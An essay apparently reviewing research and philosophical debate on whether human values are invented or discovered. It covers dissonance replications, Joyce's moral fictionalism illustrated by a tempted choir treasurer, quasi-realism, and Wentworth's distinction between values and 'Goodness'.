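*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers et al., 2024) reports an experiment on what happens when people argue for something they oppose, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most of these laboratories, the students learned that their university might raise tuition fees, and some spent up to five minutes writing arguments for the increase. The experimenters told half of these students to write and reminded the other half that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about which other policies the university should consider.

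Festinger's theory and Bem's both predict that students who felt free to refuse will change their minds more. Festinger's explanation is that they have no excuse for writing something they don't believe. Bem's is that they can't attribute their essay to obedience, just as the students paid 1 dollar couldn't attribute their praise to the money.

| What the students wrote | How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) |
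|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Arguments for the policy, under instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Suggestions on other subjects | 6.91 | 2.14 |

Writing the arguments made students slightly more favourable to the policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But feeling free to refuse made no difference, and the result did not vary significantly between laboratories.

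Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the instructed students may also have felt free, since their average of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that such students had felt even freer in nine earlier studies that were still presented as support for dissonance theory. Most of the earlier experiments were also very small. The one that Vaidis and colleagues adapted had only ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, which is too large to be credible. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory, but they have given good reasons to distrust this way of testing it.

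Vaidis and colleagues think their results also count against Bem's theory, because students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, and his theory doesn't involve discomfort. This objection is weak, because people could both feel uncomfortable and infer their attitudes from what they did. Students who felt more uncomfortable were also less favourable to the policy, which doesn't suggest that discomfort changed their minds. A bigger problem for Bem is that choice had no effect. Students who wrote only because somebody told them to had little reason to infer that they supported higher fees, but their attitudes moved just as far as the others'.

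The most natural explanation is that students who had to think of arguments found some of them convincing. A student might realise, for example, that higher fees could pay for smaller classes. The student already cared about small classes and has learned something about fees, so no value has been invented or discovered. The students in Strandberg and colleagues' study may have persuaded themselves in a similar way. That would help to explain why those who gave reasons changed more, but not why those who gave no reasons changed at all.

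### Stable values

People's values are fairly stable, which we wouldn't expect if people were constantly inventing them to fit whatever they had just done. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by David Sears and Carolyn Funk that followed people for almost four decades. Party affiliation was stable, and only a minority of individual political attitudes fluctuated, mostly in gradual and consistent ways. Psychologists who study values more directly ask people how important they find broad aims such as security, tradition, achievement and helping others. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley did this with nearly 4,000 New Zealanders over three years and reported in 2016 that people mostly kept their positions relative to one another, so those who cared more than most about tradition at the start generally still did at the end.

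This is good evidence against the idea that people make up their values afresh each time somebody asks. It doesn't show that people discovered their values, because invented values can be stable too. Suppose a bag contains one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Drawing red represents a generous act, and drawing blue an ambitious one. Each act makes the person see themselves as slightly more generous or ambitious, and so makes another such act more likely. A single draw can change the share of red balls by up to about seven percentage points after ten draws, but by less than a tenth of a point after a thousand. The share settles, but it could have settled anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent.

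Discovery is more like drawing from a bag that always contains 70 per cent red balls. The share of red among your draws will settle too, but always near 70 per cent. In a single life, the two processes can look the same. To tell them apart, we would have to let the same person live several times and see whether they ended up with the same values.

Identical twins are the nearest thing we have to this. Twin studies generally find that their values are more alike than those of fraternal twins, but still differ a lot. If the first bag starts with seven red balls and three blue ones, the share of red will usually end up around 70 per cent. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen thinks that people begin with inborn drives, so he would also expect identical twins to invent somewhat similar values. Long-term stability and the resemblance between twins therefore fit both views.

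### What behaviour leaves out

Almost all these experiments measure what people say about their attitudes, which isn't what Wentworth and Lorell mean by values in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, so the choice-blindness experiments don't refute their view. The experiments show that researchers can easily change people's beliefs about what they value, at least on subjects that rarely affect them. Wentworth and Lorell could accept this, since they think such beliefs are often wrong.

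In their theory, values summarise a person's rewards, whereas in the FIAT hypothesis they summarise the person's behaviour. The two summaries can easily differ. Someone who has taken the same crowded train every morning for twenty years has behaved consistently, but may never have enjoyed the ride. Someone who grew up far from the sea and was too poor to travel may be happy whenever they see a picture of it. Their rewards suggest that they value the sea, even though nothing they have done does.

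The two theories also differ on when values affect decisions. A purpose you read into your past behaviour can't have guided that behaviour, though it may guide what you do next. On Wentworth's account, the brain uses its estimate of a person's values to make decisions, and may do so before the person looks back on their behaviour. A child can share a toy because she cares about her brother, even if she has never thought about what kind of person she is.

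According to the FIAT hypothesis, people adopt goals that make sense of their past behaviour, so the lawyer's six years of doing little but practising law should have strengthened their goal of practising it. They left to teach instead, although the only teaching they had done was occasionally explaining the law to trainees. Their rewards explain this choice much better, because casework left them flat and the trainees cheered them up. Plenty of people give up something they never much enjoyed after years of commitment, which is evidence that people discover their values, but plenty also stay in such jobs because they have already put so much into them, which is evidence for the FIAT hypothesis.

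Benson-Tilsen could reply that people use their rewards to choose between interpretations of their past. This would supply the missing rule and explain why the lawyer took the hours with the trainees more seriously than the years of casework. But then rewards would largely determine which values people form, and his hypothesis would be much closer to Wentworth and Lorell's.

Behaviour may also change what people find rewarding. In 2010, Keise Izuma and colleagues repeated the free-choice experiment with foods while scanning people's brains, and controlled for Chen and Risen's problem. After people rejected a food they liked, they rated it lower, and activity in the striatum, a region involved in processing reward, fell too. Striatal activity isn't a simple measure of reward, and a preference between snacks is very different from a value such as honesty. But if choices can change what people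 find rewarding, people could invent a value by interpreting what they did and later find that their feelings match it.

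## Can people act on values they believe to be fictions?

In the choice-blindness experiments, people moved towards opinions they mistakenly took to be their own. It is less clear whether a value could guide someone who knew it was made up. Moral fictionalists recommend that people let ideas of right and wrong guide them in much this way. The philosopher Richard Joyce, the best-known defender of this view, holds that all moral claims are false but that we would do well to keep thinking in moral terms. He argued for this in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) and again in *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024).

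### Why keep a false morality?

As Gerritsen (2022) explains in *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism*, Joyce's original case for error theory depends on a view about reasons. Moral obligations are supposed to give people reasons to act whatever they want, so a thief can't escape the obligation not to steal by not caring about it. But Joyce thinks our reasons for acting always depend on our own aims and preferences, and he concludes that there are no such obligations. He blames natural selection for our tendency to see such demands in the world anyway.

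Joyce's 2024 book makes three independent arguments for error theory. Jaquet finds none of them persuasive in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (2025). The first appeals to naturalism, and Jaquet objects that it presupposes a world containing only physical facts. The second holds that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs, but Jaquet thinks Joyce's reasons for distrusting them fail. The third is that moral facts require moral responsibility, which nobody has. Jaquet replies that people do have some form of responsibility, and that some moral facts don't require it. For example, it may be bad that an earthquake kills a child, though nobody is to blame. This seems right about badness, but wrongness is harder to separate from blame.

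So error theory is far from established, but we can still ask what people should do if they come to accept it. Philosophers call this the "now what" problem. Joyce treats it as a practical question about what would serve error theorists best. In *Morality* (2025), a review named after Joyce's book, Stephen Morris lists three benefits Joyce expects from thinking in moral terms. Moral thinking ends deliberation that might otherwise go on forever, signals allegiance to the values of one's society, and prevents weakness of will. Morris points out that the first two are benefits only if the prevailing norms are good, so Joyce's case depends mainly on the third.

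Most people have selfish reasons to behave decently most of the time. They fear punishment, want a good reputation and generally like the people around them. But these reasons lose much of their force when behaving badly would bring an immediate gain. Joyce thinks people resist temptation better if they tell themselves that they simply must not do something, because they then stop weighing costs and benefits. In one of his examples, a man who wants to get fit tells himself that he must do fifty sit-ups every day. This isn't true, since forty would sometimes be enough. But if he lets himself stop at forty today, he may stop at twenty tomorrow, so he does better to treat fifty as non-negotiable. He can do this without believing that his fitness depends on the last ten.

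### The choir's ticket money

Suppose the treasurer of a choir is alone with £200 in ticket money that nobody else has counted. She puts the chance of being caught at 5 per cent, and the loss if she is, in friends and perhaps her job, at £10,000. The expected loss is £500, so on a calm day she would leave the money alone. But her rent is due, and she begins to wonder whether 5 per cent is too pessimistic. At 1 per cent the expected loss is only £100, and the theft seems worthwhile. If her first thought had been "that would be stealing", she might never have estimated the risk.

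Some thefts would leave her better off, so it isn't obvious that she should rule them all out. Suppose she will have 50 chances to steal in her life, and that stealing would gain her £150 in ten of them and lose her £300 in the other forty. With perfect judgement she would steal ten times and gain £1,500, but five mistakes among the forty bad chances would wipe out that gain. Unless she judges more than seven in eight of the bad chances correctly, she does better never to steal. People who have noticed themselves playing down risks will probably prefer a rule against stealing.

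A moral believer gets this protection by believing that stealing is wrong. The treasurer is an error theorist, so Joyce advises her to accept that stealing is wrong without believing it. She should make moral thinking a habit, because if she decided on each occasion whether to pretend, she would be calculating again. Once it is a habit, she will seldom think of her error theory. Joyce compares this to being caught up in a film. Morris reports his claim that her attitude will have "the same phenomenology of belief", meaning that it will feel the same from the inside. It isn't belief, because when she thinks critically about morality, as in a philosophy seminar, she will say that nothing is really wrong.

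Morris doubts that Joyce's account is consistent. The rule against stealing has to be final, or it won't stop a person from calculating whether to steal. But Joyce also says fictions have an advantage over beliefs because a person can drop a rule when it no longer serves her interests. If she knows all her rules are open to review, Morris says, they may lose much or all of their power to motivate her.

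People can treat a rule as fixed at one time and open to revision at another. A tennis club can change its rules at the annual meeting, but a losing player can't change them during a match. Joyce's proposal can work if the treasurer reviews her morality only in calm moments. But a strong temptation tends to make people ask why they should obey a rule, so the fiction probably works best against small temptations, such as overcharging the choir for stamps.

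### Illusions old and new

Joyce's proposal would look much safer if people were already doing something similar. Mark Kalderon argued in *Moral Fictionalism* (2005) that they are, a position known as hermeneutic fictionalism.

Kalderon argues mainly from disagreement. If you add up a restaurant bill and an equally careful friend gets a different total, you ought to check your sum. Suppose instead that you think abortion is permissible and meet someone equally informed and reasonable who thinks it is wrong. Kalderon thinks you could reasonably feel no obligation to look into the matter again. He concludes that accepting a moral claim is not the same as believing it. In his view, the claim states a supposed fact, but accepting it is mainly an emotional response that makes certain features of the situation stand out as reasons.

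If Kalderon is right, the treasurer has little to worry about, because nobody ever needed moral beliefs to resist temptation. But his argument is weak, because people are just as stubborn about vaccine safety, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about it. Some people also reconsider their moral views when they meet a thoughtful opponent.

Jason Stanley has two objections to hermeneutic fictionalism in general, both covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that people would surely know if they were pretending, and that autistic people, who often find make-believe difficult, have no corresponding difficulty with the kinds of talk that fictionalists say depend on it. These objections are less damaging to Kalderon, who can largely accept both because he doesn't claim that moral speakers are playing a game of make-believe. But then "fictionalism" is a slightly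 misleading name for his view, which is about accepting claims for reasons other than their truth.

Nadeem Hussain finds a revolutionary fictionalism in Nietzsche. Nietzsche wrote that nature is always without value, and that people gave things whatever value they seem to have. He also admired "free spirits" who create new values. In his 2007 essay "Honest Illusion", Hussain asks how anyone could create values while believing that nothing is valuable. He answers that free spirits make believe that things are valuable in themselves while knowing that they aren't, which makes the illusion honest. The model is art, as when we enjoy the depth in a landscape painting while knowing that the canvas is flat.

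Free spirits are bolder than Joyce's treasurer, who keeps an old rule because it is useful, but they face a problem she doesn't. If every claim about value is false, so is the claim that it would be good to pretend. Presumably free spirits can reply that they just want to pretend, as children do, who rarely start a game because they have judged it worthwhile. On a rival reading, Nietzsche meant literally that people give things value. If they do, the things have that value, much as a present belongs to whoever receives it, and free spirits have no illusions.

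Games are some evidence that honest illusions are possible. A chess player can care intensely about the safety of a wooden king during a game. But she stops caring when the game ends, and few people would put the game ahead of something as important as a daughter's wedding.

### Afraid of the green slime

A philosophical puzzle about novels and films bears on whether a fiction can motivate anyone. Colin Radford raised it in 1975 by asking how we can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. It seems that readers fear for characters, that fearing for someone requires believing they are in danger, and that readers don't believe this of people they know never existed. These three claims can't all be true. Radford saw no good way to give up any of them and concluded that our feelings for characters are incoherent.

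Kendall Walton rejected the first claim. In "Fearing Fictions" (1978) he describes Charles, a man watching a horror film in which a green slime oozes towards the camera. Charles grips his chair, his heart pounds, and afterwards he says he was terrified. Walton thinks Charles wasn't literally afraid of the slime. He had "quasi-fear", which includes the pounding heart and tense muscles, and was playing a kind of game with the film in which these sensations counted as fear. Walton's evidence is that Charles didn't try to call the police or warn his family, as someone who even half believed in the slime would have done.

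If Walton is right, this is a problem for Joyce, because the emotions we feel in make-believe differ from ordinary ones in their connection to action. The treasurer could have all the sensations of guilt as she looks at the money and still pocket it.

Other philosophers, including Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll, gave up the second claim instead, because they think we can really fear something we only imagine. Someone standing behind a solid rail at the top of a cliff may be frightened by the thought of falling, though they know they are safe, and may well step back. Joyce's view depends on something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that fictions can produce real emotions and that mental images often move people more than calculations do. The cliff example suggests he is right about this much.

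But resisting a real temptation demands more than a novel does. A reader can care about Anna Karenina without giving anything up, and wants to stay absorbed in the story. The treasurer has to give up £200, so she has a motive to stop going along with the fiction. She can do this the way we calm ourselves during a frightening film, by reminding herself that it isn't real.

A little direct evidence suggests that pretending can help people resist temptation. In a 2017 study by Rachel White and colleagues, 180 children aged four and six did a dull task for ten minutes and could take a break whenever they liked to play a game on a tablet. The researchers told some of the children to pretend to be a hardworking character such as Batman, which didn't require them to believe it. These children spent more of the time on the task than children who thought about themselves in the usual way. But the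 benefit may have come from stepping back from their own feelings rather than from the pretence, since children who thought of themselves by name also did better. The task also lasted only ten minutes, so it would be rash to infer that an adult could resist embezzlement for forty years in the same way.

### Abolish it, believe it or change it

Joyce needs to show only that the fiction works better than the alternatives, not that it always works. One alternative is to give up moral thinking and language, as the abolitionist Richard Garner recommends. Garner thinks moralising does more harm than good because it makes quarrels harder to settle. Two neighbours who want different things from a hedge can compromise, but if each thinks the other is violating a right, compromising feels like giving in to wickedness. Abolitionists also point out that people would still have kindness, habits and laws,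 so the treasurer might still leave the money where it is because she likes the choir.

Morris thinks Joyce dismissed this alternative too quickly, because Joyce largely assumes that morality is beneficial overall. As counter-evidence, Morris cites a 2016 study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Eight of the ten countries where people put the least emphasis on morality had less favourable attitudes to violence than average, while seven of the ten where people emphasised it most had more favourable ones. He adds that people usually justify wars in moral terms. This is suggestive, but the countries presumably also differ in wealth, religion and recent history, any of which could explain the pattern. And two sides that both make moral arguments for a war might have fought it without them. Morris himself claims only that morality's defenders can't take it for granted that morality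 does more good than harm. He isn't trying to establish that it does more harm.

Joyce replies that he is advising a population of informed error theorists, who would keep only the parts of morality that had proved useful. Morris answers that we don't live among such people. If one error theorist plays along with the prevailing norms, she may strengthen beliefs that lead her neighbours to do harm.

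Gerritsen shows that Joyce's reply has another problem. The treasurer's only reason to adopt a moral fiction is that it helps her get what she wants, so she should adopt whichever fiction helps the most. That is very unlikely to be the morality she grew up with. She can depart from it only so far, because nobody is likely to feel a moral duty to avoid tax, however profitable. But Gerritsen argues that the most useful fiction would resemble David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain between self-interested people, which leaves out many familiar obligations, such as those to animals, which have nothing to bargain with. This matters because Joyce had hoped to show that accepting error theory needn't change ordinary life very much.

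Jonas Olson recommends that error theorists go on believing moral claims in everyday life, and remember only when doing philosophy that those claims are false. People often do something like this, although it sounds impossible. You may know that a friend exaggerates and still believe his story while he is telling it. The advantage is that real beliefs should hold up better than pretence under practical pressure. Joyce objects that cultivating beliefs against the evidence is a bad policy, because the habit may spread to subjects where mistakes do serious harm.

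It is unclear how much Joyce and Olson disagree. Both want the treasurer to feel and talk like a believer when she is in the box office, and to deny that anything is wrong when she is in the seminar. Joyce thinks she believes what she says in the seminar, while Olson thinks she believes different things in the two places. If Joyce is right that acceptance feels and motivates just like belief, the choice between their advice makes little difference to how safe the ticket money is. If he is wrong, Olson's advice is safer for the money, though it may be worse for her thinking.

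In "Revolutionary Expressivism" (2013), Sebastian Köhler and Michael Ridge suggest instead that error theorists change what moral words do. "Stealing is wrong" would express disapproval of stealing rather than describe a supposed moral fact, so people could say it without believing a falsehood or pretending. Disapproval also motivates people directly, so the treasurer wouldn't have to worry about whether a fiction could restrain her.

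The new language would have to do everything the old one did, which is difficult. Someone who says "if stealing is wrong, then so is getting your brother to steal" hasn't expressed disapproval of anything, so the proposal needs a further account of what such sentences mean. Philosophers who think moral words already express attitudes have worked on this problem for decades, and Köhler and Ridge can use any solution they find. The treasurer may also want the word "wrong" to do more than express her feelings. Her disapproval of stealing may be weakest on the day the rent is due, which is when she most wants a rule that doesn't depend on how she feels. A settled disapproval, including of letting her standards slip, might be enough, but she would need to have it already.

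Pretence looks like a reasonable second best for someone who can't believe in morality and can't do without it. *Should the Mathematical Fictionalist be a Moral Fictionalist too* points out that giving up moral and evaluative language altogether would require a radical change in how we speak and think. That is a good reason not to start with abolition, though it doesn't show that the change would be for the worse.

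### Is quasi-realism fictionalism?

Fictionalism is also connected to the view that moral words already express attitudes. Simon Blackburn starts from attitudes such as disapproval and tries to explain how people can still be entitled to talk about moral truth, knowledge and mistakes, a project he calls quasi-realism. If it succeeds, quasi-realists can say everything in ordinary life that a believer in moral facts would say, including that slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it.

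David Lewis was sympathetic to moral fictionalism. Hussain notes in *The Return of Moral Fictionalism* that the cover of *The Myth of Morality* quoted him calling it "an idea whose time has come". In an essay published posthumously in 2005, Lewis argued that quasi-realism is a form of fictionalism too. If quasi-realists agreed with realists about everything, they would simply be realists, so at some point, perhaps only in a book on philosophy, they must say something that realists wouldn't. Lewis compared this to a preface in which a storyteller warns that what follows isn't to be taken as the literal truth. After such a preface, the quasi-realist can talk exactly as the realist does without claiming that what they say is literally true.

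Blackburn rejected this in a reply called "Quasi-Realism no Fictionalism". Fictionalists need a contrast between what is true in the story and what it would take for the story to be literally true. We understand what it would take for a real detective to have lived at 221b Baker Street, and we know that none did. Blackburn thinks that "cruelty is wrong" allows no such contrast. He has no conception of a further fact that the world happens to lack, so he has nothing to disown. He also isn't pretending that cruelty is wrong, because he really is against it.

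Blackburn seems to have the stronger argument here. Lewis was right that quasi-realists and fictionalists have something in common, since both talk like realists in everyday life and add a qualification when discussing philosophy. But the qualifications differ. Joyce's treasurer says in philosophical discussion that stealing isn't really wrong, and she could use that as an excuse when she is alone with the money. A quasi-realist treasurer's qualification gives her no such excuse, because she says that stealing is wrong and then explains what she is doing when she says so.

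### Collecting for charity in Boston

Whether doubts about moral facts make people behave worse is an empirical question. Young and Durwin (2012) tested something close to it in *Moral realism as moral motivation*. Durwin stood near subway stations in Boston, collecting for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 passers-by stopped to talk. Before describing the charity, he asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong, wherever you come from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked the other 47 neither question.

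People who heard the first question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups, a difference that would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. The second question made no detectable difference. Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know what the study was about, which is important because Durwin did know.

They then put similar questions to 200 people online and asked how much of a hypothetical $20 they would consider giving to a charity of their choice. The second question now said that it was up to each person to discover their own moral truths, and the control group answered a question about online studies instead.

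| Question before the request | People analysed | Average amount | Share who would give something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some things are just right or wrong | 74 | $9.86 | 80 per cent |
| Each person discovers their own moral truths | 58 | $7.32 | 90 per cent |
| Online studies are beneficial | 59 | $6.17 | 90 per cent |

The first question raised the average mainly by making more people offer the full $20. In the street, it had also increased the share of people willing to give something. Here that share was a little lower than in the other two groups, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

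These results may not favour moral belief over moral fiction as much as they seem to. Nearly everybody agreed with whichever question they heard, although the two questions point in opposite directions. So the questions can't have measured people's settled views, and probably didn't change them much. They may only have made one thought more prominent for a minute or two. The first question also comes close to urging people to do what is right. In *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, moral prompts raised donations to charity by 44 per cent. So encouraging people to think about what is right may be enough to make them give more, whether or not they think of it as an objective fact. People who have just told a stranger that some things are simply right may also want to appear sincere.

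No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment, and similar findings have a poor replication record. Young and Durwin cite a study by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in which people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less afterwards than people who recalled books they had read. When 25 laboratories repeated that study, the reminder had no observable effect on cheating, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. The Experimental Philosophy Blog concludes more generally that small prompts like this don't radically shift people's moral judgements. We should therefore be cautious about the experiment's finding that donations doubled, which is based on 138 people.

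Even if the result is sound, it doesn't count for much against Joyce, because nobody in the experiment was a fictionalist. The people who heard the second question had just agreed that there are no right answers, which is the thought Joyce wants fictionalists to keep out of their minds in daily life. They gave no less than the control group, which is slightly encouraging for him, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. A better test would follow people who had become error theorists and compare those who kept up moral thinking as a habit with those who dropped it.

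### Valuing without pretending

The treasurer's difficulty comes from knowing that her rule against stealing is false. Wentworth and Lorell's theory avoids this difficulty. Suppose she looks forward to rehearsals all week and feels sick when she imagines the choir finding the cash box empty. On their account, these reward signals are evidence that she values the choir, and she can believe that she does. If somebody persuades her that values are fictional in the way Harry Potter is, her belief can still be true, because it requires only the pattern in her rewards. She doesn't have to pretend anything or avoid thinking about philosophy when she is alone with the money.

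The two kinds of fiction also differ in whether people can choose them for their usefulness. Joyce's error theorist chooses a moral rule because it is useful, and should give it up if it stops being useful. According to Wentworth and Lorell, nobody can choose their values this way. The treasurer could not choose to value bookkeeping just because valuing it would be useful. Accepting their theory also doesn't commit anyone to error theory, because a person who believes in moral facts and a person who denies them could agree about what the treasurer values and which of her rewards show it.

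But a belief about her values can't serve the purpose Joyce gives to morality. The thought that stealing is wrong is supposed to stop her regardless of what she wants. "I value the choir" is only a claim about what she wants, so if her rewards showed that she cared more about the £200, it would give her no reason to leave the money in the box.

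## Does calling values fictional weaken the demands of morality?

If the choir's treasurer valued £200 more than the choir, Wentworth and Lorell's theory might seem to imply that she should take the money. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth argues that what people value differs from what they call good. He thinks we should keep the useful parts of conventional morality, discard the rest and pursue what we value. Some readers thought this licensed cruelty.

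### Yearning and teaching

Wentworth suggests finding out what you value by imagining various things and noticing which fill you with longing, a feeling he calls "yumminess". His own list includes a mathematical theory of how minds work, a great night of dancing, and sitting alone on his balcony watching the city. He writes loosely that values *are* roughly this feeling. When a reader pressed him, he said that values are definitely not the feelings themselves, and referred to the 2024 essays, in which feelings are only evidence of values.

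He uses "Goodness" to mean whatever people tell one another to value. Parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films taught him that Goodness meant sharing, following rules, and not stealing or picking his nose. He calls it a "memetic egregore", roughly a collective creature made of ideas that spread from person to person. Some of these ideas help people trust one another. Others, he suspects, spread because some people are easily disgusted, because obedient children are less trouble, or for political reasons. Values and Goodness overlap, especially in love, but he sees no reason to expect them to match.

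Wentworth thinks we mostly don't choose our values, because we have little control over what we yearn for, though people can sometimes deliberately learn to like a thing or build a new association. His main example is gay men in societies that condemned them. Most could not stop being attracted to men, and the condemnation just added shame, or made them hide their feelings and live with the loneliness. He therefore finds it rather silly for Goodness to include rules about what people should yearn for.

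This is a good objection to moralising about feelings, but a lot of morality is about actions. One reader pointed out that people can change what they do even when they can't change what they yearn for. A man may be unable to stop envying his brother, but he can choose not to spread rumours about him.

Another reader complained that Wentworth's account treats a gay man the same as a heroin addict whose neighbours disapprove of heroin, since both yearn for something that other people condemn. The reader thought they differ in what they want to want. In the reader's view, the addict is right that he would rather not want heroin, but a gay man who says he would rather not want men is wrong about himself. That seems sensible, but defending it requires saying which desires are faults, and Wentworth's theory has no clear way to do that.

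### Albert

Wentworth warns against imitating a character called Albert, who sees that Goodness doesn't match his values, rejects all of it, and does whatever feels yummy at the moment. In one version, Albert has little empathy and cheats whenever it is convenient, then is astonished when people who trust one another exclude him. In others, he spends without thinking ahead and goes broke, defies authority and goes to prison, or ignores hygiene and gets very sick. Wentworth concludes that people have to follow much of Goodness to satisfy their own values in the long run.

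In all these stories Albert himself ends up worse off. A reader asked about an Albert who gains by cheating while somebody else loses. Wentworth answered that most people feel terrible when they cheat others, so few would really gain. If this Albert is an exception, Wentworth would wish him luck in fulfilling his values but also try to stop him, because Wentworth wants other people to do well too.

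The reader doubted that decency comes so naturally. Slavery was common, and people in most times and places thought wars of conquest were glorious. The reader thought we feel as much empathy as we do mainly because of generations of moral teaching. Wentworth replied that moral teaching hasn't reliably promoted cooperation either. History gives both views some support. The reader credited early Christians with the first orphanages, but later Christians preached crusades.

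Wentworth was frustrated that people kept hearing his view as advice to exploit everyone else. His reply, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), compares the dispute to old debates about religion. A believer asks what would stop people from stealing and killing if they rejected God. An atheist says that most people don't much want to hurt others, and that laws can deal with the rest. A cleverer believer points out that laws aren't enough, because a society works far better when people don't cheat even if they could get away with it, and religion encourages that. A cleverer atheist replies that we can have this benefit without most of the religion, such as the belief that it was righteous to kill every man, woman and child in Jericho. Wentworth then repeats the dialogue with "Good" in place of "God".

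The comparison does show that someone can keep the rule against theft without accepting everything else their parents taught them. A reader asked how anyone would pick out the good parts, since the dominant moral systems are the ones that beat their rivals, and a set of rules chosen for being nice might not survive the competition. Wentworth's essay doesn't answer this.

A bigger weakness in the comparison is that the atheist has arguments for believing that God doesn't exist, whereas Wentworth shows only that people learn about goodness from parents, teachers and books. Most of us learned about Jupiter the same way, and it is real. The moral counterpart of atheism is error theory, and neither essay argues for it.

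His definition of Goodness also makes it hard to say that a whole society is wrong about what is good. When most people approved of slavery, they spread the message that it was acceptable, so by this definition it was part of Goodness. The few who called slavery wrong were surely not mistaken about what most people thought. One reader of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* reported using the word "good" to propose what the norms should be, not to describe existing ones.

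Wentworth could have defined goodness the way he and Lorell define values, as whatever people's beliefs about goodness refer to. Whether goodness exists would then be an open question, and listing the messages people spread would not settle it.

### Norms that people make their own

Byrnes objected that Wentworth had left out norms that people absorb. He imagines a twelve-year-old girl who loves wearing a crop-top with giant sweatpants, because older teenagers and celebrities have convinced her that it looks wonderful. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. In bed she arranges her pillows in a way she has never mentioned to anyone. Her desire to arrange the pillows that way is her own, and kindness is a norm she has not absorbed. Her taste in clothes fits neither description, because she got it from other people but is deeply enthusiastic about it and would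 be insulted if anyone said she was only copying.

Wentworth accepted that the clothes can be part of her values. If the style itself excites her, she values it, wherever she got the idea. If she is mainly anxious about fitting in, or longs for people to like her, she values being liked. He contrasted both cases with people who tell themselves they value something because they think they should, but don't feel it.

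This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves much less of Goodness to discard. A child who learned from her parents to love honesty still values honesty. Another critic said that Wentworth had sorted some values by where they came from and others by how they feel, which is like dividing computers into laptops and those that run Unix. Many values that people pick up from their culture also feel "yummy", so anyone who rejects Goodness and follows their feelings will still follow much of what their culture taught them.

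Absorbed norms can also be terrible. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the foundations of ethics, mentioned communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth agreed that an idea that takes hold of someone's feelings becomes one of their actual values. He compared this to heroin, because people usually have good reason, given their present values, to avoid such a change. But once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from that person's own point of view, to undo it.

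A second commenter agreed with Byrnes that Wentworth was using the word "values" oddly, and gave an example of a value without yearning. The commenter is committed to helping sick friends, but finds the thought of buying groceries and leaving them on a sick friend's doorstep mostly annoying and not at all yummy.

Wentworth doesn't seem to have answered this directly, but he told another reader that some things matter to us mainly as a means to other things, and needn't feel yummy themselves. The commenter may find the shopping tedious and still long for the friend to get better. Someone else pointed out that fear and disgust are also evidence of values, so the commenter could also imagine the friend lying ill with nothing to eat. If that thought is painful, then under Wentworth's theory helping can express something the commenter values.

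If the commenter never feels anything at either thought, then on Wentworth's theory they have a principle but not a value. That may be an odd use of the word "value". Even so, lacking a value in this sense doesn't imply that the commenter has no reason to bring the groceries.

### A bargain between people

Abram Demski (2025), in *In Defense of Goodness*, agrees with Wentworth that goodness differs from what any one person values, but doesn't want to discard it. He argues that a single person's values are already a compromise, because the brain probably contains several learning systems, which may receive different rewards and have to settle on what the person will do. He thinks goodness is a similar compromise between people. Someone who says "I like loud music" only reports a preference, but someone who says "loud music is good" invites objections from anyone who dislikes it. A group works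 out what to aim for together through such arguments, and calls the result "good". Demski thinks that when two groups conflict, they should try to bargain and form a larger one.

Wentworth largely accepted the point about the brain. His main disagreement was that the claims about goodness we hear are mostly the ones that spread best, not the results of bargaining. A claim can spread even when it is bad for everyone involved, as online outrage often is. He thought a word for the outcome of a fair bargain across a whole society would be useful, but "good" doesn't mean that, and no such bargaining process exists.

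Each of them seems right about some rules. "Return what you borrow" seems like a rule people would agree to, while widows seem unlikely to have agreed to a rule that they must wear black for life. Neither writer estimates how much of ordinary morality is of each kind.

Even a bargain may not be what people mean by goodness. Demski suggests we can see the negotiation as discovering what is good, but Dai objects that people can change its outcome by becoming more powerful. Suppose two neighbours share a garden. One wants all of it wild and the other wants none, and they settle on an average of the two, weighted by bargaining power. With equal power, they leave half wild. If the first neighbour doubles her power through a lucky investment, they leave two-thirds wild. If goodness is the outcome of the bargain, her investment has changed what is good. Dai thinks most people who believe in objective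 morality would reject this.

Demski says that goodness includes care for animals, but animals can't bargain. They benefit only if some of the people bargaining care about them.

### The sadist

Dai's most difficult case for Wentworth is a man who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, although his parents and everyone else have taught him that it is wrong. Unlike the sadist Wentworth and Lorell had already discussed, he feels no reluctance. The argument that he should torture animals has five steps.

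1. A person's values are whatever their reward signals depict.
2. This man's reward signals depict cruelty to animals as valuable.
3. So he values cruelty to animals.
4. What a person should do depends, in the end, only on that person's own values.
5. So he should torture animals, unless it would cost him too much of something else he values.

Wentworth first gave a practical reason not to torture animals, which is that other people hate it and he would probably want to stay friends with them. He then went further and said that if basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they "should-according-to-their-own-values" torture lots of them. He thinks this is controversial mostly because people want their own values to be the one true good for everybody.

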